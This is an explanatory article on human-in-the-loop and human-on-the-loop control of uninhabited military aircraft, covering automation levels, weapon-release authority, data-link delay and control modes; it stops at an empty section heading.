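# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of uninhabited military aircraft

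## What in-the-loop and on-the-loop control mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of dividing decisions between a person and a machine. In military aviation the terms come up mostly with uninhabited aircraft, which carry no one on board. An operator on the ground or in another aircraft controls or supervises them through a data link, a radio or satellite connection that carries commands out and pictures and status reports back. Many writers call them unmanned, uncrewed or remotely piloted aircraft. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006), in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*, written for a NATO task group, preferred "uninhabited" because women as well as men serve in the armed forces.

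With a human in the loop, the machine cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person can intervene in time.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe an operator's role in a given action. Within the same minute, an aircraft may stay level, follow a route, point its sensors and fire a missile, and the operator's role can differ for each. Much of the confusion about the terms comes from applying one of them to a whole aircraft.

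### Three aircraft

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven aircraft that carries cameras and missiles. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it from a ground station, often by satellite. They work much as they would in a cockpit, with the pilot using a stick and throttle and the crew firing the weapons. Before the newest American types first flew, Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that keeping one such remotely piloted aircraft on station around the clock took about 200 people and an unbroken high-bandwidth link.

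The RQ-4 Global Hawk is a large unarmed surveillance jet that flies well above airliners. The crew loads a route before take-off, and the flight computer follows it. The pilot has no stick and makes changes by choosing commands from menus with a keyboard and mouse.

The US Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programmes cover semi-autonomous jets that fly with crewed fighters and take tactical orders from an operator. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered two designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and it intends to field about 1,000 aircraft in all, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It bought the mission autonomy software, which turns tactical orders into manoeuvres and tasks, separately from a pool of six vendors. Earlier that year, two of those vendors began flying their software on the two prototypes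 under a common government standard, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*. The division of work between pilot and aircraft therefore depends partly on software that the Air Force can replace without changing the airframe.

In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A in flight (the Y marks a prototype), and the onboard software interpreted them and flew the manoeuvres, according to Stassis (2026) in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*. The fighter's control equipment is modest, with tablets and cables among the parts of the F-22 control kit listed in the Air Force's budget proposal for 2026, according to TWZ. The Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres the aircraft flew or what software it ran, according to Airforce Technology in *F-22 directs YFQ-44A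 drone in airborne autonomy test*. Outsiders can therefore learn about the style of command from the flight, but rather little about how much the software can handle.

### Loops inside loops

Engineers use "loop" for a circuit of cause and effect. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting and turns the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it measures next. An autopilot does the same with altitude or heading. A person is in the loop when the circuit depends on that person to observe and respond, as when a pilot watches the horizon and moves the stick. In supervisory control, a computer does the continuous steering, while the person sets its goals, watches it and intervenes when needed.

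In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) described flying one uninhabited aircraft as a set of nested loops. The innermost loop is guidance and motion control, which keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which includes reaching waypoints, arriving over a target on time, and staying out of threat areas and no-fly zones. The outermost is mission and payload management, where someone interprets the sensor data and decides what to do about it. They drew a fourth loop, for the health of the aircraft's systems, with a dashed line because a busy operator attends to it only now and then.

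The loops are nested because each one depends on the loops inside it. An aircraft that is not in stable flight cannot follow a route, and one that has lost its route cannot keep watch on a target. The operator also has to attend to the inner loops first. Someone who has to fly the aircraft by hand has little attention left for the mission, and Cummings and colleagues linked numerous crashes of the MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, to operators who prioritized these tasks incorrectly.

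Distance is another reason to automate the inner loops. If the data-link delay is long compared with the aircraft's response time, a remote pilot's corrections arrive too late to steady it. Draper and colleagues pointed out that manual control of the inner loops may then be impossible, in which case the operator has to depend on the onboard guidance.

Cummings and colleagues did not give weapon release its own loop, so it falls under payload management. The following comparison of the three aircraft treats weapon release separately, because a pilot can usually correct a wrong turn but can rarely take back a missile.

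| Job | MQ-9 Reaper | RQ-4 Global Hawk | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable flight | Pilot by stick, or autopilot while the pilot watches | Flight computer | Flight computer |
| Navigation | Pilot steers or sets a course | Computer follows a loaded route; pilot changes it by menu | Software chooses manoeuvres to suit the order; pilot can redirect |
| Mission and sensors | Crew | Crew assigns sensor tasks | Pilot sets the task; software carries it out |
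| Weapon release | Crew fires | No weapons | A human operator decides, according to the Air Force |

On this account, the CCA has its human on the loop for flight and in the loop for weapon release. The claim about flight is based on what observers could see in the F-22 test, while the claim about weapon release is based on official assurances. In February 2026 the U.S. Air Force (2026) stated that a human retains authority over weapon release "throughout development and testing". By July it had broadened the commitment. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) calls human oversight a foundational principle of the programme and says that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon.

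In July, a YFQ-44A made the first missile shot by a CCA, firing an inert AIM-120, a medium-range air-to-air missile, at a virtual target, as Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 in November, according to Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*. Before that shot, the Air Force used flights with inert weapons to check that the aircraft executed operator commands precisely, according to a statement quoted by Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*.

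General Dale White, who oversees the programme, added in the July release that the tests showed the aircraft can execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". This fits a little awkwardly with the assurance that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons". White's phrase could mean that the pilot picks a target and orders the shot, and the aircraft performs every step between the order and the launch. It could also mean that the pilot sets limits in advance, such as an area and a type of target, and the aircraft chooses when to fire. In that case the pilot has approved a class of shots, and each one goes ahead unless the pilot objects. The assurance supports the first, narrower reading, but the published wording does not rule out the second.

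### What happens when the operator says nothing

Because the labels are ambiguous, a better test is what happens when the operator does not respond. Under approval control the action does not happen, while under veto control it goes ahead. Human-factors researchers, including Cummings and colleagues, call these management by consent and management by exception. If the human is out of the loop, neither silence nor an objection affects the action.

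An aircraft may receive no answer because the operator considered the action and declined it, was looking at another screen, or sent an answer that the data link failed to deliver. In all three cases, an aircraft under approval control does not act, even if the operator wanted it to, while an aircraft under veto control acts, even if the operator tried to stop it. A broken link therefore moves a human from on the loop to out of the loop without any change to the design, unless the aircraft is programmed to hold fire when it loses contact.

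A veto also needs time. Suppose the machine announces an action and waits for a period *W* before carrying it out. The announcement takes *d₁* to reach the operator, the operator takes *t* to notice, understand and decide, and the veto takes *d₂* to travel back. The operator is on the loop only if

*d₁ + t + d₂ < W*.

Operators of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement during the invasion of Iraq, according to Cummings and colleagues. Over a link with a one-second delay each way, the same window would leave an operator 13 seconds to notice and understand what was happening. Confusing displays can easily make that take longer, which in practice puts an operator who is nominally on the loop out of it.

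### Levels and stages of automation

The distinction between approval and veto is older than the military terms for it. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated underwater machines. They ranked the ways a human and a computer can share a decision on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the human decides everything, and at level 10 the computer does, with no human say. From level 2 to level 4, the computer goes from offering options to narrowing them to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its chosen action if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes the action in time. From level 7 upward the human learns of the action only afterwards, if at all.

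At levels 5 and 6, the computer finds the options, picks one and executes it. At level 5 it needs the human's approval before executing, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action in time. For a single discrete action, then, levels 1 to 5 correspond to a human in the loop, level 6 to a human on the loop, and the levels above to a human out of the loop.

The obvious weakness of a single scale is that deciding is only part of what an operator or a machine does. To address this, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work into four stages in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000): acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Designers can automate each stage to a different level.

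In an air-to-air shot, for example, a radar detects an object (acquisition), software classifies it as a hostile fighter (analysis), a person or software selects it as the target to attack (decision), and the aircraft prepares and launches the missile (implementation). A pilot who must approve the shot is in the loop at the decision stage, but may have had no part in the classification and no independent means of checking it. White's remark about an autonomous employment sequence could refer to the implementation stage, which would be compatible with a human decision to fire. Neither he nor the Air Force specified how much of the analysis the pilot sees.

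### Where "on the loop" came from

The US Air Force did much to spread the term "on the loop" in military use through its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, a long-range planning document from 2009. The loop in this plan is the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting (OODA) that the American fighter pilot John Boyd used to describe combat, rather than the engineer's circuit. The planners expected computers eventually to run that cycle in millionths or billionths of a second, too fast for a person to take part in each turn. People would increasingly be on the loop, monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The planners did not limit this to flying, but they made any authority for machines to make lethal decisions conditional on political and military leaders first resolving the legal and ethical questions.

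Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for banning weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, applies the phrase to the use of force. It calls a weapon in-the-loop if it selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, on-the-loop if it does so under the oversight of a human who can override it, and out-of-the-loop if it does so with no human input. It also treats an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. A human whose veto arrives too late has the same problem.

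So the phrase acquired two senses. In one, a person supervises flight. The aircraft turns, climbs and changes formation without announcing each move, and the supervisor corrects it afterwards if the result looks wrong. Sheridan and Verplank's level 6 describes this poorly because there is no waiting period before each turn. Late intervention is still useful because the flight continues. In the other sense, a person can veto an attack, and the veto is useless unless it comes before a single irreversible event.

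The CCA can be called in-the-loop or on-the-loop, depending on whether the term refers to its weapons or its flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine, writing about autonomous wingmen in general, described their human flight leads as "on the loop" because the aircraft would fly and manoeuvre by themselves. In the same passage, the flight leads verify and consent to any use of weapons, which makes those weapons in-the-loop by Human Rights Watch's definitions. A reader who knew only those definitions and heard the CCA called an on-the-loop aircraft would conclude that it fires unless the pilot objects, but the Air Force has promised that it will not fire unless a human consents.

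Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, uses the opposite term for an arrangement very close to the magazine's. In Visser's imagined scenario, an F-35A leads MQ-28 Ghost Bats, which are Australian uninhabited jets, against enemy air defences. The Ghost Bats recommend a change of formation, and the mission commander authorises them to make their own small manoeuvres but keeps authority over lethal effects. Visser presents this as a case for keeping the human in the loop.

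### Does the language hide who controls what?

Critics have argued that such loose vocabulary does harm. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made an early version of this argument about numbered scales of autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The Board considered these scales unhelpful to designers because they draw attention to the computer rather than to how computer and operator work together. It recommended that designers state explicitly which cognitive functions belong to the person and which to the computer, and recognise that the division may change with the phase of the mission and the level of command. The Board's criticism was of numbered scales rather than the phrase "in the loop", but using any single label for a whole aircraft has the same defect.

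Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to the habit of mentioning a human in the loop to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. They attribute the problem partly to a confusion between two kinds of loop. In a control loop, information flows in from sensors and instructions flow back to the machinery. In an information loop, a person only hears what is going on, as when a colleague promises to keep someone "in the loop". Readers may therefore assume that a person has control when that person only receives information. Military authors have long used the phrase loosely. Draper and colleagues, for example, wrote that operators of uninhabited vehicles "will always be in the loop in some fashion", a sense broad enough to cover almost any human role.

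Wilson and colleagues direct their objection mainly at AI systems that support decisions in fields such as health care and finance, and they accept that robotic control contains a real loop. An uninhabited aircraft seems to have such a loop. The operator receives pictures over the data link, sends commands back, and sees the aircraft's response in the next pictures. The objection therefore has limited force for flying and navigation, but more for targeting. When software combines data from several sources into a recommendation that a person accepts or rejects, the process looks much like the decision systems they criticise, even though a robot carries out the result.

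The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are still useful, but they are best applied to one function of a weapon at a time. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. A precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself, and sometimes navigates by itself, but a human chooses its target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, but its other functions are not autonomous. Identifying which functions each weapon performs without a person is more useful than asking which weapon is more autonomous.

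Applied to the CCA, the method replaces the slogan "a human is in the loop" with claims that a tester could check. One such claim might be that the aircraft will not launch a missile until the pilot approves that particular target, and will not launch if the link fails before the pilot does so.

Even a correct label for each function establishes only what happens by default. It does not show what the operator could see, how long they had, or whether they thought before approving. Wilson and colleagues want descriptions of human–machine systems to cover these matters. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike the system recommends is in the loop by every definition given above. Yet such an operator exercises little, if any, judgment over the use of force, as the US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons conceded in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh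 quote.

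## What changes when the pilot leaves the aircraft

A pilot in a cockpit learns much about the aircraft without trying, from a change in the engine's sound or a tremor in the seat. A remote operator knows only what the sensors pick up and the data link delivers. The operator also waits longer for the aircraft to respond, can lose contact with it, and has nobody aboard to deal with unexpected events. Designers have to make up for each loss by adding a sensor or display, or by automating the task that depended on what is missing.

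### What a remote crew no longer feels, hears or sees

Williams (2008), in *Documentation of Sensory Information in the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, asked manufacturers which cues reached their pilots when something went wrong, and compared the answers with what a pilot aboard would notice. A pilot aboard can recognise an engine failure from six cues, which are the noise, the instruments, a warning tone, vibration, the feel of the controls and, with more than one engine, a swing of the nose. A remote pilot has only the instruments and the tone. A pilot aboard also has six cues for icing and six for a stall, while a remote pilot has one for icing and two for a stall. In a stall, the wing loses lift because air no longer flows smoothly over it.

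The cues pilots lose when they leave the aircraft are mostly the ones that need no attention. A pilot in the cockpit hears an engine falter wherever they are looking, but has to look at a gauge to read it, and sharp vision covers only about one degree of the visual field. Williams cites a 1973 experiment in which observers always detected a DC-3 airliner five miles away when they looked straight at it, but less than 20% of the time when it was 10 degrees from where they were looking.

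In April 2006, a Predator B, the type the Air Force calls the Reaper, crashed in the Arizona desert after its pilot accidentally shut off the engine while moving control from one workstation to another. The pilot saw the nose dip on the forward camera picture and took this for a lost data link. An alarm sounded, but the station used the same tone for every warning, and a technician who heard it thought the satellite connection had been lost. Williams suggests that the pilot's experience in crewed aircraft may have made the mistake more likely, because pilots in a cockpit can hear and feel an engine failure. Missing cues contributed to between a sixth and a fifth of the accidents for three of the four military types he reviewed, and to 3% for the fourth, though the reports often had too little detail for a firm judgment.

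The pilot also sees less from a control station. Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness (knowing what is happening around the aircraft, what it means and what is likely to follow), explained in the National Academies' *Human-Systems Integration Issues for UASs and Automation Technologies* (2018) that the sensors give a very narrow view, often point away from the direction of flight and produce poor pictures. Limited link capacity is part of the problem. Baghal noted in a US Air Force staff college paper that the Predator and Reaper need a great deal of satellite bandwidth for video, and that satellite capacity had not kept pace with the sensors. More cameras would widen the view but could also need more bandwidth. Williams describes one way round this, in which the control station draws the surrounding terrain from a stored database and sets the live picture inside it.

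Researchers have also tried to restore some of the lost sensations. In *Motion feedback improves performance in teleoperating UAVs* (2014), participants hovered a simulated aircraft while a motion platform moved them by varying amounts, and the motion helped them control it. Williams describes two cheaper methods. Draper, Ruff and colleagues (2000) vibrated the pilot's joystick for one second when turbulence began, which alerted pilots better than the shaking camera picture did, with or without a tone. Lam, Mulder and van Paassen (2007) made the joystick push back as a simulated aircraft neared a building, and participants had fewer collisions.

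Adding sound has had more mixed results. In *An Investigation of Sensory Information, Levels of Automation, and Piloting Experience* (2012), Williams had 32 people fly a simulated uninhabited aircraft. Half were pilots of crewed aircraft and half had no flying experience. Sound improved their responses to engine failures but not to failures of heading control. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Two-Sense Worth*, a summary of the experiment, many pilots noticed the aircraft drifting off its heading before any warning appeared, but only when the station was silent. Some participants evidently saw the drift, placed the cursor over the recovery button and waited for the warning, so an alarm can apparently lead people to delay their response. Before an engine failure, participants with sound could also hear the engine running. This may matter, but the experiment could not separate the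 effect of the engine sound from that of the alarm.

These remedies have practical limits. A vibrating joystick is of little use when the aircraft flies itself and the operator has no reason to hold the stick, and a turbulence alarm that goes off at every bump soon becomes a nuisance. Williams thought the cost of a moving platform would probably far outweigh the benefit. He found that manufacturers had mostly done little to restore the missing cues, although he saw the trend towards automation as a response to the problem. In Marchbank's *The unseen hand*, Mitchell Bannink, an airline first officer who also flies drones, similarly says that designers use automation to compensate for cues a remote pilot lacks, such as the rush of air in a dive, and that the pilot comes to rely on it more.

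The 2012 experiment gives this approach some support, since participants with more automation generally flew more accurately and reported less work. But it lasted only about 40 minutes, too short to show much about boredom. The loss of sensation also has one advantage, because a remote pilot is immune to the false impression of turning or climbing that the inner ear can give a pilot in cloud. Williams was less sure how soon a remote pilot would notice a real change in the aircraft's attitude (its tilt relative to the horizon).

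### How long a command takes

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 km. A command has to travel up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, which takes at least 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The picture that shows the result takes at least as long to return, so the shortest possible delay between giving a command and seeing its effect is

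*T = 4 × 35,800 km ÷ 299,800 km/s ≈ 0.48 seconds*.

That figure assumes the operator and the aircraft are both directly beneath the satellite. If both are at the edge of its view, the paths are longer and the delay rises to about 0.56 seconds. Ground networks and the processing of commands and video add further delay.

Published totals are considerably higher. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* (Thirtyacre, 2022) gives a typical range of 0.25 to 1.0 seconds each way for control beyond the horizon, based on a 2005 Dutch defence report. The operator therefore waits 0.5 to 2.0 seconds to see a response. SatNews (2009) reported a two-second delay for US Air Force aircraft controlled by satellite from halfway around the world. The Air Force avoided this delay during take-off and landing by keeping separate crews near the front, who controlled the aircraft over a direct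 radio link.

Satellites in lower orbits can shorten the path. A satellite 1,000 km overhead would add about 0.01 seconds to the round trip. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, tested a low-orbit link on one with the US Air Force and Marine Corps, and early results indicated a significant reduction in delay, according to SatNews (2023). But a lower orbit does not by itself speed up the equipment and networks, which would account for about 1.5 seconds of a two-second delay over a geostationary link.

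The pilot of an F/A-18 fighter sees the result of moving the controls in less than a tenth of a second, according to Milliman's *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*. Milliman describes US Navy tests in which operators landed simulated Predators and Pioneers, a smaller reconnaissance type, while engineers added delay to find the point at which the operators lost control. The operators crashed hundreds of times. One said that when the aircraft did not respond he put in more control, and "then it all catches up and I overcorrect the other way."

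### Why delay forces automation

His experience follows from the arithmetic of oscillations. Suppose a gust leaves the aircraft rocking from side to side, and the operator pushes against each swing as it appears on the screen. If the rocking has a frequency of *ω* radians per second and the total delay is *T* seconds, each correction arrives late by a phase lag of

*φ = ωT* radians.

At a lag of 180 degrees, or half a cycle, a push meant to oppose the swing reinforces it. A delay of 1.5 seconds at a frequency of 2 radians per second produces a lag of 3 radians, or about 172 degrees. Even a skilled operator's corrections are then almost exactly the opposite of what the aircraft needs.

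| Delay before the operator sees a response | Lag at 2 radians per second (one cycle in about 3 seconds) | Lag at 0.2 radians per second (one cycle in about 31 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s: upper figure for a crewed F/A-18 | 11° | 1° |
| 0.48 s: geostationary path alone | 55° | 6° |
| 1.5 s | 172° | 17° |
| 2 s: satellite control as reported in 2009 | 229° | 23° |

Trouble starts well before 180 degrees, because an aircraft takes time to respond even to a correction that arrives at once. In a simple textbook model, the operator sees a deviation *x* and commands the aircraft to return at a rate proportional to it:

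*dx/dt = −K x(t − T)*.

Here *K* measures how forcefully the operator corrects. The deviation dies away only if *K* times the delay *T* is less than π/2, a lag of 90 degrees. With a delay of 0.48 seconds, *K* can be as high as 3.3 per second, but with a delay of two seconds it has to stay below 0.8. An operator can therefore keep a delayed aircraft under control by correcting gently, or by making one change and waiting to see its effect. Neither method can stop a disturbance that grows faster than the operator can safely correct it.

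Thirtyacre tested the effect of delay on 29 fighter pilots in 348 simulated dogfights. Each pilot flew 12 fights, covering six total delays from zero to 1.25 seconds at a high and a low starting speed. He scored their final positions from −1, directly in front of the opponent, to +1, directly behind it. A delay of 0.25 seconds made no significant difference, and the pilots often failed to notice it. At 1.25 seconds, the average score fell by 0.41 in the fast fights and 0.47 in the slow ones. In preliminary trials with delays of 1.5 seconds or more, pilots had severe trouble controlling the aircraft and often hit the ground.

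The errors resembled those in the model. With short control delays, pilots rolled too far or not far enough, and as the delay grew they often ended up pointing the opposite way from the one they wanted. The delay also reduced their situation awareness, because they became absorbed in getting the last manoeuvre right and only occasionally checked what the opponent was doing.

A dogfight is an extreme case, so these limits do not apply directly to a Reaper circling in calm air. The simulated aircraft also outperformed its opponent, which let some pilots keep the advantage even with a delay of 1.25 seconds. But every geostationary link has a longer delay than the 0.25 seconds that Thirtyacre found acceptable for manual control.

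Thirtyacre recommended automating airspeed and giving the pilot a display that predicts how the aircraft will roll. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, found that well-designed interfaces, some of them predictive, could partly make up for delayed and degraded camera pictures. A predictive display can calculate how the aircraft will respond to a known command, but it cannot predict a gust. Some fighter-like airframes are also unstable without constant correction. If a deviation doubles every half second, it grows sixteenfold during a two-second delay, so only an onboard computer can react in time.

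The right-hand column of the table shows why some tasks need not be automated. Even with a two-second delay, corrections to a slow change arrive only slightly late, so an operator can still adjust a route or move a search area from another continent. The aircraft therefore has to run only the innermost of the nested loops itself, and a person can still control the outer ones. Sensors can be an exception. Hill and Moore, of the Air Force Institute of Technology, built a simulation to study aircraft that mark a target with a laser for a guided weapon, because satellite delay may reduce the laser's accuracy and therefore the weapon's. In that case, the operator can choose the target while an onboard tracker keeps the laser on it.

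### A link that can fail, and nobody aboard

Cockpit cables seldom come loose, but the radio links that remote pilots depend on do drop out. Alan Hobbs, a human-factors researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Marchbank that no link works all the time and that remote pilots have to be ready to lose it. Engineers can make the loss less likely. In a demonstration reported by Defense Advancement, equipment on an MQ-9B, a newer relative of the Reaper, switched between satellites in different orbits within seconds. A gap of a few seconds hardly matters for route planning, but an aircraft that rocks once every three seconds can go through more than a full cycle in that time. The aircraft therefore has to stabilise itself and carry a plan for what to do if contact does not return.

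The absence of a person aboard is harder to compensate for. *Human Systems and Enabling Technologies*, part of a 1996 US Air Force study, argued that automation would not make people less important, because nobody can anticipate every event in a flight. Engineers can analyze the failure of each component on its own, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With 100 components, there are 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 sets of three, and an enemy may cause other events that the engineers did not anticipate.

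Designers can still automate the first response to failures they expect. If an engine fails on one of Textron's small Aerosonde aircraft, the software cuts the electrical load and turns the aircraft toward base, which gives the operator time to think, according to a company manager quoted by Marchbank. For everything else, the remote operator needs a way to intervene. The 1996 study warned that without one, the operator has to improvise with existing commands, such as moving a waypoint to make the aircraft do something its designers never planned. Even with good controls, the operator can act only on what the sensors show and cannot smell smoke as a pilot aboard could.

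| What the operator loses | Sensor or display that can help | Function to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Felt motion | Attitude display; moving platform | Keeping the aircraft level and recovering from unusual attitudes |
| Sound of engine and airflow | Engine instruments; artificial engine noise | Monitoring the engine and responding first to a failure |
| Vibration and feel of the controls | Ice and stress sensors; vibrating joystick | Preventing stalls and excessive speed |
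| Wide vision | More cameras; terrain drawn around the live picture | Keeping clear of terrain and other aircraft |
| Immediate response | Predictive display | Stabilisation, airspeed control and tracking of a chosen target |
| Guaranteed connection | Link-strength display; backup satellites | Carrying out a stored plan when the link fails |
| Person on the spot | Displays that help diagnose faults; controls for unplanned changes | Procedures for expected failures |

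### What the crew's absence makes possible

The most obvious gain is that no crew is aboard to be killed or captured. Hill and Moore described uninhabited aircraft as suited to tasks too dangerous for crewed ones. The absence of a crew matters more because uninhabited aircraft crash more often. Endsley presented Air Force data showing a mishap rate six times that of crewed aircraft. A commander may accept losing equipment at a rate that would hardly be acceptable with crews aboard.

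Endurance no longer depends on how long one person can stay alert. An MQ-9B flew for more than 48 hours in May 2017, according to its maker, GA-ASI (2018). Six crews working eight-hour shifts could cover two days, and each could go home afterwards. Hobbs pointed out that a remote pilot may hand over to a colleague on another continent. Handovers add risk because the incoming crew has to work out what is going on. The Arizona crash began with a transfer between two workstations in the same control station.

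A crew on the ground can also call in an engineer, an intelligence analyst or a lawyer while the aircraft is still over its target. Hobbs, however, was concerned about managers who come into the control station and interfere, and suggested borrowing the airlines' "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars distractions during critical phases of flight.

Designers of an aircraft without a cockpit can leave out the seat, oxygen and other equipment that keeps a pilot alive, and can build it to turn harder than a human body could stand. In Thirtyacre's simulator, pilots made turns at up to 11 times the force of gravity, while crewed fighters usually stay within about nine. The extra agility helped offset the delay, though a simulation cannot show what an airframe built for such turns would cost.

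### Fewer people aboard, but not always fewer people

An uninhabited aircraft still needs a large organisation behind it. SatNews reported in 2009 that each Air Force patrol needed a three-person team in the United States, a separate launch and landing crew in the theatre, and four aircraft: one on station, one on its way there, one returning and one under repair. At that rate, the 50 simultaneous patrols that the Air Force wanted by 2011 would have required 200 aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that one round-the-clock patrol takes about 200 people, which suggests that those at the controls are a small minority. The rest presumably maintain the aircraft, run the communications links and study the pictures.

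Automation has since reduced the number of people needed near the front. GA-ASI demonstrated automatic take-off and landing by satellite on the MQ-9B, and said this would remove the need for a control station and flight crew at the aircraft's base. The Air Force now trains Reaper students to take off and land by satellite, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automatic takeoff and landing capability* calls the reduction in people and equipment dramatic. Some of the work has only moved, because someone still has to supervise the landing from elsewhere. The aircraft also still needs fuel and repairs.

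It is unclear whether uninhabited aircraft are cheaper overall. Air & Space Forces Magazine argued that doing without life support could help the Air Force buy more aircraft, and quoted Frank Kendall, then the service's civilian head, who expected future uninhabited aircraft to provide "the quantity we need at a reasonable cost." Critics can point to the 200 people, and to Kathy Abbott of the US Federal Aviation Administration, who told the National Academies workshop that when the Navy tried to automate its littoral combat ships, it needed more staff than planned, and more senior ones. Neither point settles the question, because ships are a loose analogy and a crewed aircraft that had to keep watch around the clock would also need relief crews, spare aircraft and many mechanics. A fair comparison would cost both fleets for the same hours on station, including satellite capacity and aircraft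 lost in accidents.

### What separation requires

An aircraft controlled through a geostationary satellite needs onboard stabilisation. The case for it is weaker over a short direct link. In 1996 Predator crews still took off and landed by hand, while the designers of DarkStar, an American reconnaissance aircraft of the same period, set out to automate the whole flight from taxiing onwards. An aircraft needs a plan for lost link at any distance, because otherwise nobody will have decided what it does when contact ends.

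Moving the pilot out of the aircraft does not create the same need for automatic target selection. A two-second delay in the picture matters little to someone who spends a minute deciding whether to attack. If the target is moving, an onboard tracker can follow it once a person has chosen it.

Most arguments for letting software decide to fire do not depend on the pilot's absence. The 1996 study gave the example of shooting down a ballistic missile just after launch, when an automatic system might need the authority to fire because a human could not respond in time. A pilot in a cockpit would face the same deadline, so the case for automatic firing here rests on the speed of the engagement. Limited bandwidth is also a reason to have software pick out possible targets and send only those pictures, but that automates the analysis and can leave the decision to a person.

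Jamming is the best argument that separation itself calls for automatic target selection, because an aircraft cut off from its operator cannot receive approval to attack. Even then, commanders could have it hold fire, or attack only a target that someone approved before the link failed. Letting it choose a new target would allow it to do more while out of contact, but commanders would have to weigh that military advantage against the loss of human control.

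## How much of the flying to automate

An aircraft on a satellite link has to keep itself stable, but designers still have to decide how much of the steering, route planning and landing to automate. They can choose from four control modes, ranging from moving a stick to giving a tactical order, and many aircraft offer more than one. The US Navy and Marine Corps began using the Pioneer, a small reconnaissance aircraft, in 1985. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) reports that its crews could fly it with a joystick, set its speed, altitude and heading with knobs, or let the autopilot follow stored GPS coordinates.

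### From the stick to the tactical order

Under direct stick control, the operator makes every correction, so pictures and commands have to arrive continuously and with very little delay. Crews of the Hunter, a twin-engine Army reconnaissance aircraft, met that condition by putting an "external pilot" beside the runway. This pilot watched the aircraft by eye during take-off and landing, and steered it with a control box like those used for model aircraft. The method needed no camera, but when the aircraft flew towards the pilot, its right was the pilot's left, so the stick seemed to work backwards. Predator pilots avoided that problem by flying from a control station, but they had to land using a forward camera with a 30-degree field of view. Stick control typically fails when a pilot misjudges or overcorrects close to the ground.

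When an operator sets a heading, altitude and airspeed, an autopilot makes the corrections needed to hold them. The link then carries only short commands and status readings, and delay does little harm. At the Hunter's cruising speed of 100 knots, a two-second delay starts a turn about 100 metres late.

This mode tends to fail when the crew do not know what the autopilot is doing. In one Hunter accident, a member of the ground crew had switched the autopilot off. The pilot's display did not show this, and the pilot, who normally flew with it on, did not notice. Williams summarises similar faults that Major Anthony Tvaryanas of the US Air Force found in the Predator. The pilot's head-up display did not show whether the autopilot was engaged. The stick had no effect while the autopilot was on, and pilots took about seven seconds to go through the four menus needed to switch it off. The autopilot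 could also command manoeuvres extreme enough to overstress the airframe.

With waypoints, planners write the route before take-off and the aircraft follows it by satellite navigation. The aircraft needs a link only to report its progress and receive changes, so this mode tolerates delays and gaps in contact. It typically fails because of a mistake in the plan. In the National Academies' *The Reality of Full Ground-Control Automation* (2018), Rob Hughes of Northrop Grumman, which makes the Global Hawk, said that a flight plan can fill several hundred pages. He valued the detail because it makes the flight predictable, but few people could be sure of finding one wrong number in a document that long.

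With a tactical task, the operator states what the aircraft should achieve, and mission autonomy software works out the manoeuvres, as in the F-22 test described in the first section. The order can be brief, but the operator also has to find out how the software interpreted it, which requires a link good enough to show the aircraft's intended actions as well as its position. This mode is too new to have much of a public accident record, so its typical failure is partly a guess. The most likely failure is that the software does something the order allowed but the operator did not intend, or acts on a mistaken picture of its surroundings.

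These modes build on one another. Tactical software produces a route, the route becomes a series of headings and altitudes, and an autopilot turns those into movements of the control surfaces. A fault in the autopilot can therefore prevent the aircraft from carrying out a sensible tactical order. Williams observed that most of the aircraft he studied were "not flown but 'commanded'", and that the operator's main job was to issue commands and check that the aircraft accepted and followed them.

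### Landing by hand and landing automatically

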